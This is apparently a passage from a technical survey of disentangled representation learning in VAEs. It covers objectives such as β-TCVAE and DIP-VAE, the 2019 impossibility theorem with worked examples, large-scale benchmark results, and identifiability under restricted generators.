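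Chen and colleagues estimate $q(z)$ from the current batch alone. A naive average over a random batch is too low because a code's density is high mainly under the image that produced it, and the batch usually leaves that image out. Their estimator always includes that image and reduces its weight to compensate. The estimate is still biased, but it needs no second network.

Chen et al. claimed that the β-VAE succeeds because it penalizes total correlation. In support, they trained 40 copies of the β-TCVAE at each setting of β and found that settings with lower average total correlation had higher average MIG. Individual runs varied widely, though, and they acknowledged that about half of the β-TCVAE runs could still perform poorly. Their best-known pictures came from celebrity photographs, in which they identified 15 attributes. Here too, some coordinates combined different features, such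 as moustaches with glasses, or smiles with shadow.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, objected that the β-VAE sets disentanglement against a good fit to the data. Their DIP-VAE (the letters stand for "disentangled inferred prior") keeps the ordinary objective and pushes $q(z)$ as a whole towards the prior. Since the exact distance is hard to compute, they match only the covariance matrix, which should have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It has two sources,

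$$\text{Cov}[z] = \mathbb{E}_x[\Sigma(x)] + \text{Cov}_x[\mu(x)],$$

the noise that the encoder adds and the spread of its means. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the means alone. That forces every coordinate to vary with the image, so if there are more coordinates than factors, one factor may end up split across several. DIP-VAE-II applies it to the total, which lets a spare coordinate consist of noise.

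Kumar and colleagues reported better disentanglement than the β-VAE, with samples about as good as an ordinary VAE's. However, matching covariances is a weaker condition than independence. For example, the sine and cosine of a random angle have zero covariance, yet knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

### Rationing information

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, thought that the limit on information itself separated the factors. They treated each coordinate of the code as a noisy channel. When the limit is tight, the encoder's Gaussians for different images overlap, and the decoder sometimes receives a code that fits another image better. This mistake harms reconstruction least when the two images look alike, so training places similar images near each other in the code. In a test on pictures of a single blurred dot,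 an ordinary VAE spread the dot's two position coordinates over four coordinates of the code, with sudden jumps between regions. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two, and the dot moved smoothly.

A tight information budget also leads the model to encode some factors before others. To find the order, the team built a simplified model that received the true factors of the 2D shapes directly, and gradually raised its total information limit from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only position, because drawing a shape even a few pixels out of place makes the reconstruction much worse. The reconstructions had the right size by 7.3 nats, the right shape by 15.4 and the right rotation by 23.8.

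The proposed training method, which later papers call AnnealedVAE, copies this schedule. It replaces the β-weighted term with $\gamma\,\lvert D_{\text{KL}} - C\rvert$, where γ is 1,000, large enough to hold the KL term near a target $C$. The target rises from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, so that the model can learn to encode each factor in its own coordinate before it has the capacity to encode the next. On a coloured version of the shapes, the coordinates encoded position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The method seemed to remove the blur, but the evidence consisted of traversals, without a disentanglement score, and for the chairs the team could not say what the right coordinates would have been.

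The β-VAE limits the information its code carries about an image, whereas InfoGAN, from 2016, increases it. InfoGAN is a type of generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. It reserves a few of those random numbers and trains another network to recover them from the finished image. The generator therefore has to give each reserved number a visible effect, which raises the mutual information between number and image. Higgins and colleagues found that InfoGAN learned either the rotation or the width of chairs, but not both in one model, and that it scored 73.5% on their 2D shapes. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, a more stable version learned only size, though the choice of network may have contributed to the poor result.

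By 2018, some methods penalised mutual information more heavily, others left its weight unchanged, and one, InfoGAN, maximised it. These approaches do not directly contradict each other, because InfoGAN's mutual information is between the generator's inputs and the images it produces, whereas a VAE's is between real images and their codes. Chen and colleagues removed the mutual-information penalty from the β-TCVAE and saw no significant difference, which suggests that the penalty mattered less than either side supposed, at least on simple images. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still described the role of mutual information as controversial.

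## The impossibility theorem, premise by premise

Statisticians were looking for independent coordinates decades before the β-VAE, using independent component analysis (ICA). In ICA, the analyst observes only combinations of hidden, statistically independent sources and tries to recover the sources. This works if the sources combine linearly. If they can combine in any nonlinear way, independence is not enough to determine them, and a 2019 theorem extends this result to disentangled representations.

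### Linear mixtures

Suppose that two independent sources are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and that the observations are the two sources rotated by 45 degrees. The pairs of source values fill a square, while the observed pairs fill a diamond. The observed coordinates are therefore dependent, because the value of one limits the range of the other. An analyst who rotates the diamond until its coordinates are independent recovers the square, and so the sources.

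Two independent standard normal sources give no such clue, because their values form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. For this reason Comon's theorem of 1994, which *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates, covers only mixtures with at most one Gaussian source, and guarantees that their sources can be recovered up to order and scale. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the analyst can look for the combinations of observations that are least Gaussian.

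### Nonlinear mixtures

In 1952 the French mathematician Georges Darmois showed why this strategy fails when the mixing can take any form. Consider people's heights and weights, which are clearly dependent. Replace each person's weight by its percentile among people of the same height. At every height, a tenth of the people are in the lowest tenth, so knowing someone's height reveals nothing about their percentile. In symbols, the new variable is

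$$g(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1),$$

where $x_1$ is height and $x_2$ is weight. The change loses no information, because height and percentile together determine the weight.

Height and this percentile are therefore independent components of the data. But the analyst could have started with weight and replaced height by a percentile, or started with the ratio of the two. Each choice gives a different pair of independent components, and the data give no reason to prefer one. Almost any quantity computed from the data could count as a "source".

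Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless something limits the mixing functions. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, summarise the construction, which handles any number of variables one at a time. It replaces each variable with its percentile among the cases that agree on all the variables already processed. The resulting coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so together they fill a cube uniformly. Any reversible rearrangement of the cube that preserves volume keeps the coordinates uniform and independent, even if it thoroughly mixes them, and infinitely many such rearrangements exist.

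Knowing that the sources are not Gaussian no longer helps, because an analyst can stretch each coordinate separately to match the true source's distribution, and the coordinates will still be independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that, unlike in the linear case, finding independent components is not the same as separating the sources.

### The theorem of 2019

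Locatello and colleagues stated the corresponding result for disentanglement as Theorem 1 of their 2019 paper. Let $d > 1$, and let $\mathbf{z}$ be a random vector with distribution $P$ and density

$$p(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(\mathbf{z}_i).$$

Then there are infinitely many bijective functions $f: \operatorname{supp}(\mathbf{z}) \to \operatorname{supp}(\mathbf{z})$ that satisfy both

$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{u})}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

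and

$$P(\mathbf{z} \leq \mathbf{u}) = P(f(\mathbf{z}) \leq \mathbf{u}) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{u} \in \operatorname{supp}(\mathbf{z}).$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ contains $d$ latent variables, and the product formula means that they are independent. The support, $\operatorname{supp}(\mathbf{z})$, is the set of values that $\mathbf{z}$ can take. A bijective function is one-to-one and reaches every value in the support, so $f(\mathbf{z})$ determines $\mathbf{z}$. The partial derivative measures how much output $i$ changes when only input $j$ changes, so the condition on it means that changing any one input changes every output. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions only at points whose total probability is zero.

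In the last condition, $\mathbf{z} \leq \mathbf{u}$ means that every coordinate of $\mathbf{z}$ is at most the corresponding coordinate of $\mathbf{u}$. These probabilities determine the distribution, so $\mathbf{z}$ and $f(\mathbf{z})$ have the same distribution, and the coordinates of $f(\mathbf{z})$ are also independent.

Suppose a program generates images from the factors $\mathbf{z}$. A second program could start from the mixed factors $\hat{\mathbf{z}} = f(\mathbf{z})$, apply $f^{-1}$ to recover $\mathbf{z}$, and then generate the image as the first does. Since $\mathbf{z}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ have the same distribution, both programs produce the same images with the same frequencies.

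Suppose that a method, trained only on the images, finds a representation that is disentangled with respect to $\mathbf{z}$. If the rival program had drawn the images, the method would have received the same data and found the same representation. But then the true factors would have been $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$, and changing one of them would change several coordinates of the representation. The method therefore has to fail for at least one of the two programs, and more data would not help. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple method that copies the labels of the nearest examples becomes reliable given unlimited data.

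This result is stronger than the earlier observation that an autoencoder can store the sum and difference of hue and position. If hue and position are independent and uniform, their sum and difference are dependent, so a penalty on total correlation would discourage that encoding. But the mixtures in Theorem 1 have zero total correlation, like the true factors, and match the prior exactly.

### Two worked examples

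The simplest case has two independent standard normal factors. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$\hat{z}_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{z}_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $\frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation does not change that distance, so $\hat{z}_1$ and $\hat{z}_2$ are again independent standard normals. But the partial derivatives of $\hat{z}_1$ and $\hat{z}_2$ with respect to $z_1$ and $z_2$ are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about $\pm 0.71$. The point $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$, and raising $z_1$ alone from 1 to 2 moves both outputs from 0.71 to 1.41.

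Rotating two uniform factors by 45 degrees would turn their square into a diamond, which a learner could detect, so the proof converts the factors to normals, rotates those, and converts back. Suppose that hue and position are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that a ball has hue 0.9 and position 0.5. On a standard normal curve, 90% of the probability lies below 1.28 and 50% lies below 0, so the ball maps to $(1.28, 0)$. The rotation takes this point to $(0.91, 0.91)$. About 82% of a standard normal lies below 0.91, so converting back gives $(0.82, 0.82)$.

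If the hue falls to 0.6 and the position stays the same, the result is $(0.57, 0.57)$. If the position rises to 0.6 and the hue stays at 0.9, the result is $(0.77, 0.86)$. Both outputs change in each case. Yet over many balls, the two outputs fill the square as evenly as hue and position did.

The general proof follows the same steps for any independent factors with a density. It converts each factor to its percentile and then to the matching point on a normal curve, multiplies the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, and reverses the conversions. The conversions act on one coordinate at a time, so only $A$ mixes the factors. By the chain rule, each partial derivative of $f$ is the matching entry of $A$ times a ratio of nonzero slopes, so it is also nonzero.

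For the infinite supply of matrices, Locatello and colleagues choose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5, build from it a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, and set $A = I - 2\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^T$. With two factors and $\alpha = 0.25$, the vector is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.87 \\ -0.87 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every value of $\alpha$ gives a different matrix. These matrices are reflections, and reflecting twice restores the original vector, so each $f$ built this way is its own inverse. The same $f$ therefore maps the true factors to the rival's factors and back, so each set is equally entangled relative to the other.

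### The premises

The argument relies on four main premises:

- The learner sees only independent samples of the observations $\mathbf{x}$.
- The true factors are independent of one another, so the prior factorises.
- Any generator is allowed.
- Success means matching the true factors, up to harmless changes.

**Independent samples.** The function $f$ preserves the distribution of single images, but it need not preserve how one image relates to the next. In the ball videos, a mixture would make both coordinates drift, so a learner that sees the frames in order could reject it. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* identifies independent sampling as the assumption behind Darmois's counterexample, and a learner can avoid that assumption by using time series or matched pairs of observations.

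**A factorised prior.** Locatello and colleagues prove the theorem only for independent factors, but they expect a similar result to hold for dependent ones. Darmois's construction suggests they are right. It can turn dependent factors into independent uniform ones, which can then be mixed and converted back without changing the original distribution. Allowing the factors to be correlated would therefore not help. It does help if the distribution of the factors changes with another variable the learner observes, such as a class label or the time of a recording. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) attributes the failure of earlier VAE models to priors that lack such a dependence.

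**Any generator.** The rival program has to undo $f$ before it generates an observation, so the rivals disappear if the learner is limited to generators that cannot undo a mixture. Linear ICA with non-Gaussian sources is the oldest example. Simon and colleagues and *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) restrict how different factors may affect the observation instead of requiring linearity. *Mechanistic Independence* needs only minimal assumptions about how the factors are distributed.

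**Matching the true factors.** Independent coordinates alone are always achievable, because Darmois's construction produces them for any continuous data. If any linear mixture of the factors counted as a match, the rotated normals would succeed, but the mixed uniforms would not, because the conversions there are nonlinear. If a representation were judged by how well it supports a later task, an entangled code could do well. But there would be no particular reason for its coordinates to correspond to hue or position, and the point of separating them was to make them readable.

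The theorem also requires a density, which means that the factors vary continuously. When factors are discrete, independence can be enough to identify them. Suppose a ball is red with probability 0.7 and otherwise blue, and independently on the left with probability 0.6 and otherwise on the right. The four possible pictures have probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. Colour and side are the only pair of independent yes-or-no coordinates that fits these probabilities, apart from reordering the coordinates or swapping yes and no.

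If both probabilities are 0.5, though, all four pictures are equally common. Whether the ball is "red and left, or blue and right" is then independent of its colour, so the learner could use that as a coordinate instead of side. The data set of 2D shapes used to test the β-VAE has the same ambiguity, because it contains every combination of factors exactly once.

### What the theorem leaves open

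Locatello and colleagues prove that no unsupervised method can disentangle the true factors for every possible generator. They do not claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible in practice. The processes that produce real data may have structure that a learner can exploit, and a method may naturally settle on the true factors rather than a mixture of them.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that both the learner and the data need inductive biases. The learner's bias selects a code, and the data must make that code the right one. For example, a preference for codes in which few coordinates change between frames selects hue and position only because each ball keeps its colour. If coloured lighting instead made a ball's hue rise in step with its position, the difference between hue and position would stay constant as the ball moved. The same preference would then select an entangled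 code, which stores that difference and the position.

### Whether the result was new

The theorem was criticised for telling specialists nothing new, and its own paper introduces it as "perhaps unsurprisingly" true. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* describes it as a slight variation on Darmois's result, and the 1999 theorem as a slight generalisation of that result. The problem is older still for Gaussian factors, since practitioners of classical factor analysis already knew that they could rotate them without changing the fit. The same paper calls it curious that many VAEs nevertheless assume Gaussian latent variables, which adds the rotation problem to the nonlinear one.

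Locatello (2021), in his doctoral thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, lists how the 2019 theorem differs from Hyvärinen and Pajunen's result. In the 2019 theorem, the observation can depend partly on chance as well as on the factors, and it can have a different number of dimensions from them. The theorem covers any factorising density, and its function maps factors to other factors, whereas Hyvärinen and Pajunen's maps observations to factors. Locatello considers the main conceptual difference to be the explicit proof that the equivalent models are entangled with one another.

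These differences matter for VAEs, which have noisy decoders and turn a few latent variables into thousands of pixels, but they are not mathematically deep. Because $f$ acts only on the factors, the process that generates the image from them stays the same, however noisy or high-dimensional it is. The complaint about novelty is therefore largely fair.

The theorem remains just as relevant to the methods of 2017 and 2018. Independence alone cannot explain their reported success, because infinitely many entangled codes are equally independent. If those systems did separate the factors, something about the networks, the training or the images must have favoured the separated code. Locatello writes in his thesis that the group's experiments started from the theorem and were originally meant to find out what favoured that code.

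## What VAEs achieve in practice, and why they separate factors at all

To test how reliably VAEs produce separated codes, Locatello and colleagues reimplemented the leading methods and the scores used to evaluate them, then compared them under the same conditions. Repeating the study would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor.

### Twelve thousand models

They tested six methods: the β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method at six strengths of its penalty (for the β-VAE, values of β from 1 to 16) and repeated every setting with 50 random seeds, which determine the random parts of training, such as the network's starting weights. Across seven data sets, this gave 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models. All of them had the same convolutional network, optimiser, ten-coordinate code and number of training steps, so the methods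 differed only in their objectives.

One data set was dSprites, a set of 2D shapes on which Higgins and colleagues had tested the β-VAE. Three others were variants of it with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. The remaining three, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, show three-dimensional objects. The team scored every model with BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP, and with a sixth metric that measures only modularity.

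The penalties reduced the dependence between coordinates in the noisy codes that the decoder receives. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, without the noise, and for most methods the total correlation of the means rose as the penalty grew stronger. This is possible because a coordinate that consists mostly of noise has sampled values that correlate weakly with everything else, even if its mean closely follows another coordinate's mean. DIP-VAE-I was the clear exception, because it penalises the covariance of the means directly.

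No method was consistently the best. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and objective and regularization strength together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random seed. The objective's share varied widely, and for BetaVAE scores it was 1% on Cars3D and 89% on the *Scream* images. In many cases, a run at a poor setting beat a run at a good one because of the seed. Reporting only a method's best run could therefore have made almost any of the six look like an improvement.

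Locatello and colleagues list several limits of their study. It used only images, most of them synthetic, with independent and evenly distributed factors. It also used a single network design and a range of regularization strengths fixed in advance, so a method might have done better outside that range.

They also tested the common argument that disentanglement reduces the number of labelled examples a later task needs. They trained predictors to recover each factor from the code, then divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. There was some sign of a benefit on Shapes3D, where codes with higher MIG and DCI gave better predictions from 100 examples when the predictor was a set of decision trees. The ratio is also a flawed measure, because a code that has lost the factors does equally badly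 with few examples and with many, and so gets a high ratio. This happened with some AnnealedVAE models on the *Scream* images. Since the methods so often failed to disentangle, the experiment gives little evidence about how useful a reliably disentangled code would be.

### Unreliable but better than chance

An ordinary autoencoder has neither noise nor a KL penalty, so it serves as a baseline in which nothing favours a separated code. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) measured an average MIG of 0.06 for such an autoencoder and 0.60 for a β-VAE on Shapes3D, and 0.09 and 0.23 on dSprites. The β-VAE's results varied a great deal between seeds, but it clearly separated the factors better than the autoencoder did.

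The impossibility theorem implies that some bias must lead VAEs to separate factors, but their objective does not seem to contain one. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that the ELBO stays the same if the encoder rotates every code and the decoder rotates it back, because rotation does not change the prior. In the same year, Burgess and colleagues wrote that it was still unexplained why the β-VAE's coordinates match the factors people recognise.

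The proof assumes that the encoder can produce any Gaussian, including one whose noise is correlated across coordinates. Actual VAE encoders add noise to each coordinate separately, so the noise's covariance matrix is zero off the diagonal. This is called a diagonal posterior. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers adopted the diagonal posterior because it made the computation easy, which is why their title includes "by accident". Burgess and colleagues had already suspected that it caused the alignment.

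### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose that an image has only two pixels and depends on a position $p$ and a hue $h$. Position has a strong effect on the first pixel, and hue has a weak effect on the second:

$$x_1 = 4p, \qquad x_2 = h.$$

If the code stores $p$ and $h$ separately, the encoder adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ to one and $\sigma_h$ to the other. This noise adds an expected squared error of

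$$16\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_h^2$$

to the reconstruction. When the noise is small, the KL penalty depends on it almost entirely through $-\ln\sigma_p - \ln\sigma_h$, so a fixed penalty fixes the product of the two standard deviations. Let the product be 0.01. The error is then smallest at $\sigma_p = 0.05$ and $\sigma_h = 0.2$, where it equals $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$. The encoder stores position more precisely because mistakes in position do more damage to the image.

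Now suppose that the code is rotated by 45 degrees, so that it stores $a = (p+h)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (p-h)/\sqrt{2}$. An error of one unit in $a$ changes the first pixel by $4/\sqrt{2}$ and the second by $1/\sqrt{2}$, which makes a squared error of $8 + 0.5 = 8.5$. The same is true of $b$, so the noise now adds

$$8.5\sigma_a^2 + 8.5\sigma_b^2.$$

With the same product of 0.01, the best choice is $\sigma_a = \sigma_b = 0.1$, which gives an error of 0.17. The rotated code contains the same information at practically the same KL penalty, but its error from noise is more than twice as large because both coordinates now affect the sensitive pixel. The encoder therefore no longer benefits from encoding one coordinate less precisely than the other. Rolínek and colleagues work through a similar decoder with three outputs, where a 45-degree rotation raises the error from 24.5 to 52.4 units.

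An encoder with correlated noise could avoid the extra error and get back to 0.08 by adding large errors to $a$ and $b$ that always nearly cancelled in $p$. The restriction to separate noise makes one set of axes better than another.

The same result can be shown geometrically. Moving either coordinate by one unit moves the image along an arrow, and with the best choice of noise, the error is proportional to the product of the two arrows' lengths. Rotating the code changes the arrows but not the area of the parallelogram they form, which is always 4 in this example. The product of the lengths is at least that area, and equals it only when the arrows are perpendicular. Training therefore favours codes whose coordinates have perpendicular effects on the image.

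If hue affected the image as strongly as position, this preference would disappear. The arrows would be perpendicular and equally long before and after the rotation, and both codes would have an error of 0.32. In the linear case, then, separate noise distinguishes between factors only if they change the image by different amounts.

### From two pixels to real images

A real decoder is not linear, but it is approximately linear near any one image. Each column of its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, gives the direction in which the image changes when one coordinate changes. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, at every minimum of a simplified training problem, these columns are perpendicular for every image.

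The simplified problem assumes that each coordinate is either precise or pure noise that the decoder ignores. Rolínek and colleagues checked this on five data sets, and the KL penalty calculated under the assumption settled to within 3% of the true one in the first tenth of training. The theorem also concerns minimising the logarithm of the error from noise, summed over images, whereas a VAE minimises the error itself. Rolínek and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the argument indirect, but show that the result also holds without the logarithm for any single image.

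*Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger et al., 2022) gives a further proof, which Simon and colleagues summarise in two steps. Adding separate noise to each latent variable makes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian perpendicular. When the noise is very small, the decoder almost exactly inverts the encoder, so the columns of the decoder's Jacobian become perpendicular too.

Perpendicular effects are related to disentanglement but do not guarantee it. Principal component analysis (PCA) also finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the data's variance each one accounts for. Zietlow and colleagues prove that a simplified VAE with a linear encoder and decoder finds the same directions as PCA. A nonlinear VAE does something similar around each image. Whether those directions match the true factors depends on the data, although Simon and colleagues prove that perpendicular effects are enough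 to identify the factors under certain conditions.

### Removing the bias

If separate noise in each coordinate is responsible, a VAE with unrestricted noise should disentangle no better than an ordinary autoencoder. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by letting the encoder output a full covariance matrix, so that the noise could be correlated across coordinates. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score, a variant of MIG, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the plain autoencoder's 0.09. They also measured how far the decoder's columns were from perpendicular, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. The β-VAE averaged 0.76, the version with full covariance 1.73, and a random decoder 1.86.

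In 2026, Simon and colleagues removed the bias in a different way. Their β-FlowVAE replaces the diagonal posterior with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns simple noise into noise with almost any distribution while keeping its density computable. They kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same. Disentanglement got worse on all five scores and both data sets (their 3DShapes is the same data set as Shapes3D). If independence were the whole explanation, disentanglement should have improved, because a more flexible posterior can match the prior better.

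| Score | dSprites, β-VAE | dSprites, β-FlowVAE | 3DShapes, β-VAE | 3DShapes, β-FlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SAP | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| BetaVAE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| FactorVAE | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

These are averages over ten seeds, and some of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. On dSprites, for example, the FactorVAE score fell by 0.05, while its standard deviation was 0.10 for both models. DCI on 3DShapes fell much more, though the β-VAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.30. A flow can make the noise non-Gaussian as well as correlated, so the flow experiment alone can't show which change lowered the scores. But the full-covariance test changed only the correlations, and it had the same effect.

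Simon and colleagues argue that training a flow to fit the data without a VAE penalises total correlation just as training a VAE does, yet ordinary flows do not usually disentangle. On artificial data with six independent factors whose effects were perpendicular, an ordinary flow had an average DCI of 0.15, a VAE had 0.48, and a β-TCVAE, which penalises total correlation more heavily, had 0.68. So penalising total correlation seems to help when combined with separate noise, but it does very little by itself.

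### When the bias favours the wrong code

Zietlow and colleagues argue that VAEs succeed on the standard test sets because adding separate noise to each latent variable favours directions that happen to match the factors the designers chose. To test this, they altered the images slightly so that the noise would favour different directions.

They trained a β-VAE several times and kept the most entangled model and the most disentangled one. They then froze both encoders and trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, making the entangled code better for reconstruction and the disentangled code worse. The pattern depended only on the image's true factors and left them unchanged. It changed no pixel by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, where 0 is black and 1 is white. They then trained new models on the altered images.

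On Shapes3D, average MIG fell from 0.60 to 0.09 for the β-VAE, from 0.58 to 0.24 for the β-TCVAE, and from 0.53 to 0.13 for SlowVAE, which also uses the order of video frames and has a theoretical guarantee of recovering the factors. Random noise of the same size did not lower any of these scores, so the structure of the pattern mattered. Changing the penalty strengths mostly did not help. Very strong penalties recovered some of the lost MIG, but only in models that had begun to drop factors from the code.

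The evidence from dSprites is weaker. The designed pattern reduced the β-VAE's MIG from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14. For FactorVAE, random noise did more harm than the designed pattern. The images in dSprites differ so little from one another that noise can hide the smaller factors, such as rotation.

A small pattern can have this effect because the encoder's noise is small too, so the effect depends on how steeply the image changes over short distances. Suppose a ripple in one pixel has a height of only 0.05 but repeats every 0.06 units along some direction in the code. At its steepest, it changes the pixel by about 5 per unit, more than position did in the two-pixel example. As long as the noise is finer than the ripple, the ripple can change which directions are best, although it hardly changes the image.

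Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which is not a VAE, was unaffected, with a MIG of 0.44 on the original Shapes3D and 0.47 on the altered version. The factors were therefore still recoverable, but PCL learns from the order of observations in time, so its result does not show that single images were enough. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether photographs and other real data have the convenient structure of the standard test sets.

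Correlated factors can cause the same kind of failure without anyone tampering with the images. Suppose two factors $u$ and $v$ each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and each controls one pixel with equal strength. The directions of greatest and least variance are then their sum and difference, with variances of $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$ and $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. The KL penalty encourages every coordinate to have variance 1. At that scale, the two arrows have lengths 1 and 1 if the code stores $u$ and $v$, and $\sqrt{1.8}$ and $\sqrt{0.2}$ if it stores the sum and difference. The product of the lengths is 1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so the entangled code has 40% less error from noise. The entangled code also has less total correlation, so the penalty on dependence and the separate noise both push training towards it.

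Träuble and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, tested this by training the leading methods on images with deliberately correlated factors. The learned coordinates reflected the correlations.

### Choosing a good run without labels

Because results vary so much with the seed, a method is useful only if someone can tell which runs succeeded. The usual disentanglement scores require knowing the true factors, so Locatello and colleagues checked whether the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the ELBO or the total correlation, which need no labels, tracked these scores. They found some correlations, but no pattern that held across data sets and scores.

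They also tried to choose settings on a data set with labels and reuse them elsewhere. They picked the method and strength with the highest score for one seed, trained with a different seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. On the same data set and score, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 62.6% with a different score, 59.3% with a different data set, and 54.9% when both were different, which is hardly better than chance. Settings carried over well only between dSprites and its coloured version. Even with a good setting, they would not have known which of its 50 seeds had worked.

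Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed training the same VAE from several seeds and choosing the models whose coordinates best match those of the others, apart from order and sign. They reasoned that disentangled codes should all be nearly the same, whereas a code can be entangled in many ways.

This works only if the bias favours the true factors. In the example with correlated pixels, every run should learn the sum and difference, so the runs would agree but all be entangled. The altered Shapes3D images could cause the same problem, since the pattern steers every VAE towards the same entangled code.

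The explanation of why VAEs align their axes suggests another test, which is to measure, without labels, how close the decoder's columns are to perpendicular. When Rolínek and colleagues trained the same β-VAE repeatedly on dSprites, the runs with more nearly perpendicular columns tended to have higher disentanglement scores. But they showed this only for one data set on which the bias happens to help. Sums and differences of the correlated pixels also have perpendicular effects, so they would pass this test as easily as the true factors.

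## Restricting how factors may produce observations

The impossibility theorem relies on alternative generators that take a mixture of the factors as input and unmix it before producing the image. If real generators have a property that these alternatives lack, a learner restricted to generators with that property may still find the true factors.

Suppose two generators $f$ and $g$ both have a given property and produce the same data. The map $h = f^{-1} \circ g$ then converts the factors of $g$ into the factors of $f$. The property is strong enough to make the class of generators that have it identifiable if every such $h$ only reorders the factors and stretches each one separately.

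Linear mixing with at most one Gaussian factor passes this test, but pictures are not linear in the properties people care about. Averaging a picture of a ball on the left with one of the same ball on the right gives two faint balls, not one ball in the middle. Researchers have therefore looked for wider classes of mixing functions.

### Distances, angles and right angles

As in the two-pixel example, changing a factor moves the picture along an arrow, which is a column of the generator's Jacobian $J$. The matrix $J^\top J$ has the arrows' squared lengths on its diagonal and their dot products elsewhere, so it is diagonal when the arrows are perpendicular. The table lists three well-studied restrictions on this matrix, each defining a class of generators that contains the one above it.

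| Restriction | The arrows | $J^\top J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | perpendicular, with length 1 everywhere | $I$ |
| Conformal map | perpendicular and equally long at each point | $\lambda(\mathbf{z})^2 I$ |
| Independent mechanism analysis | perpendicular, with any lengths | any diagonal matrix |

A local isometry preserves small distances, so a small step in any factor changes the picture by the same amount wherever the step starts. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a white square sliding over a black background. Wherever the square is, each step turns a strip of pixels white at the leading edge and an equal strip black at the trailing edge. The map from the square's position to the image is therefore an isometry, up to a constant scale.

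If $f$ and $g$ are both isometries, $h$ can only rotate, reflect or shift the factors, and linear ICA can undo the rotation. In 2021, Horan, Richardson and Weiss proposed using an existing algorithm to find the isometric code and ICA to find its axes.

If the square can also change size, the generator is no longer an isometry, because a larger square has longer edges and a sideways step changes more pixels. The arrows are still perpendicular. Growth turns pixels white at both the left and right edges, while a sideways step turns pixels white at one edge and black at the other, so the two edges' contributions to the dot product cancel. Rescaling size by a constant also makes the arrows equally long at each point, so the generator is conformal.

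Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved identifiability results for conformal maps. The argument is short when all the factors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Both sets of factors then fill a cube evenly, so the map $h$ between them must preserve volume. A conformal map stretches equally in every direction at each point, so one that preserves volume does not stretch. Therefore $h$ is a rigid motion of the cube onto itself, which can only reorder the factors or reverse their scales.

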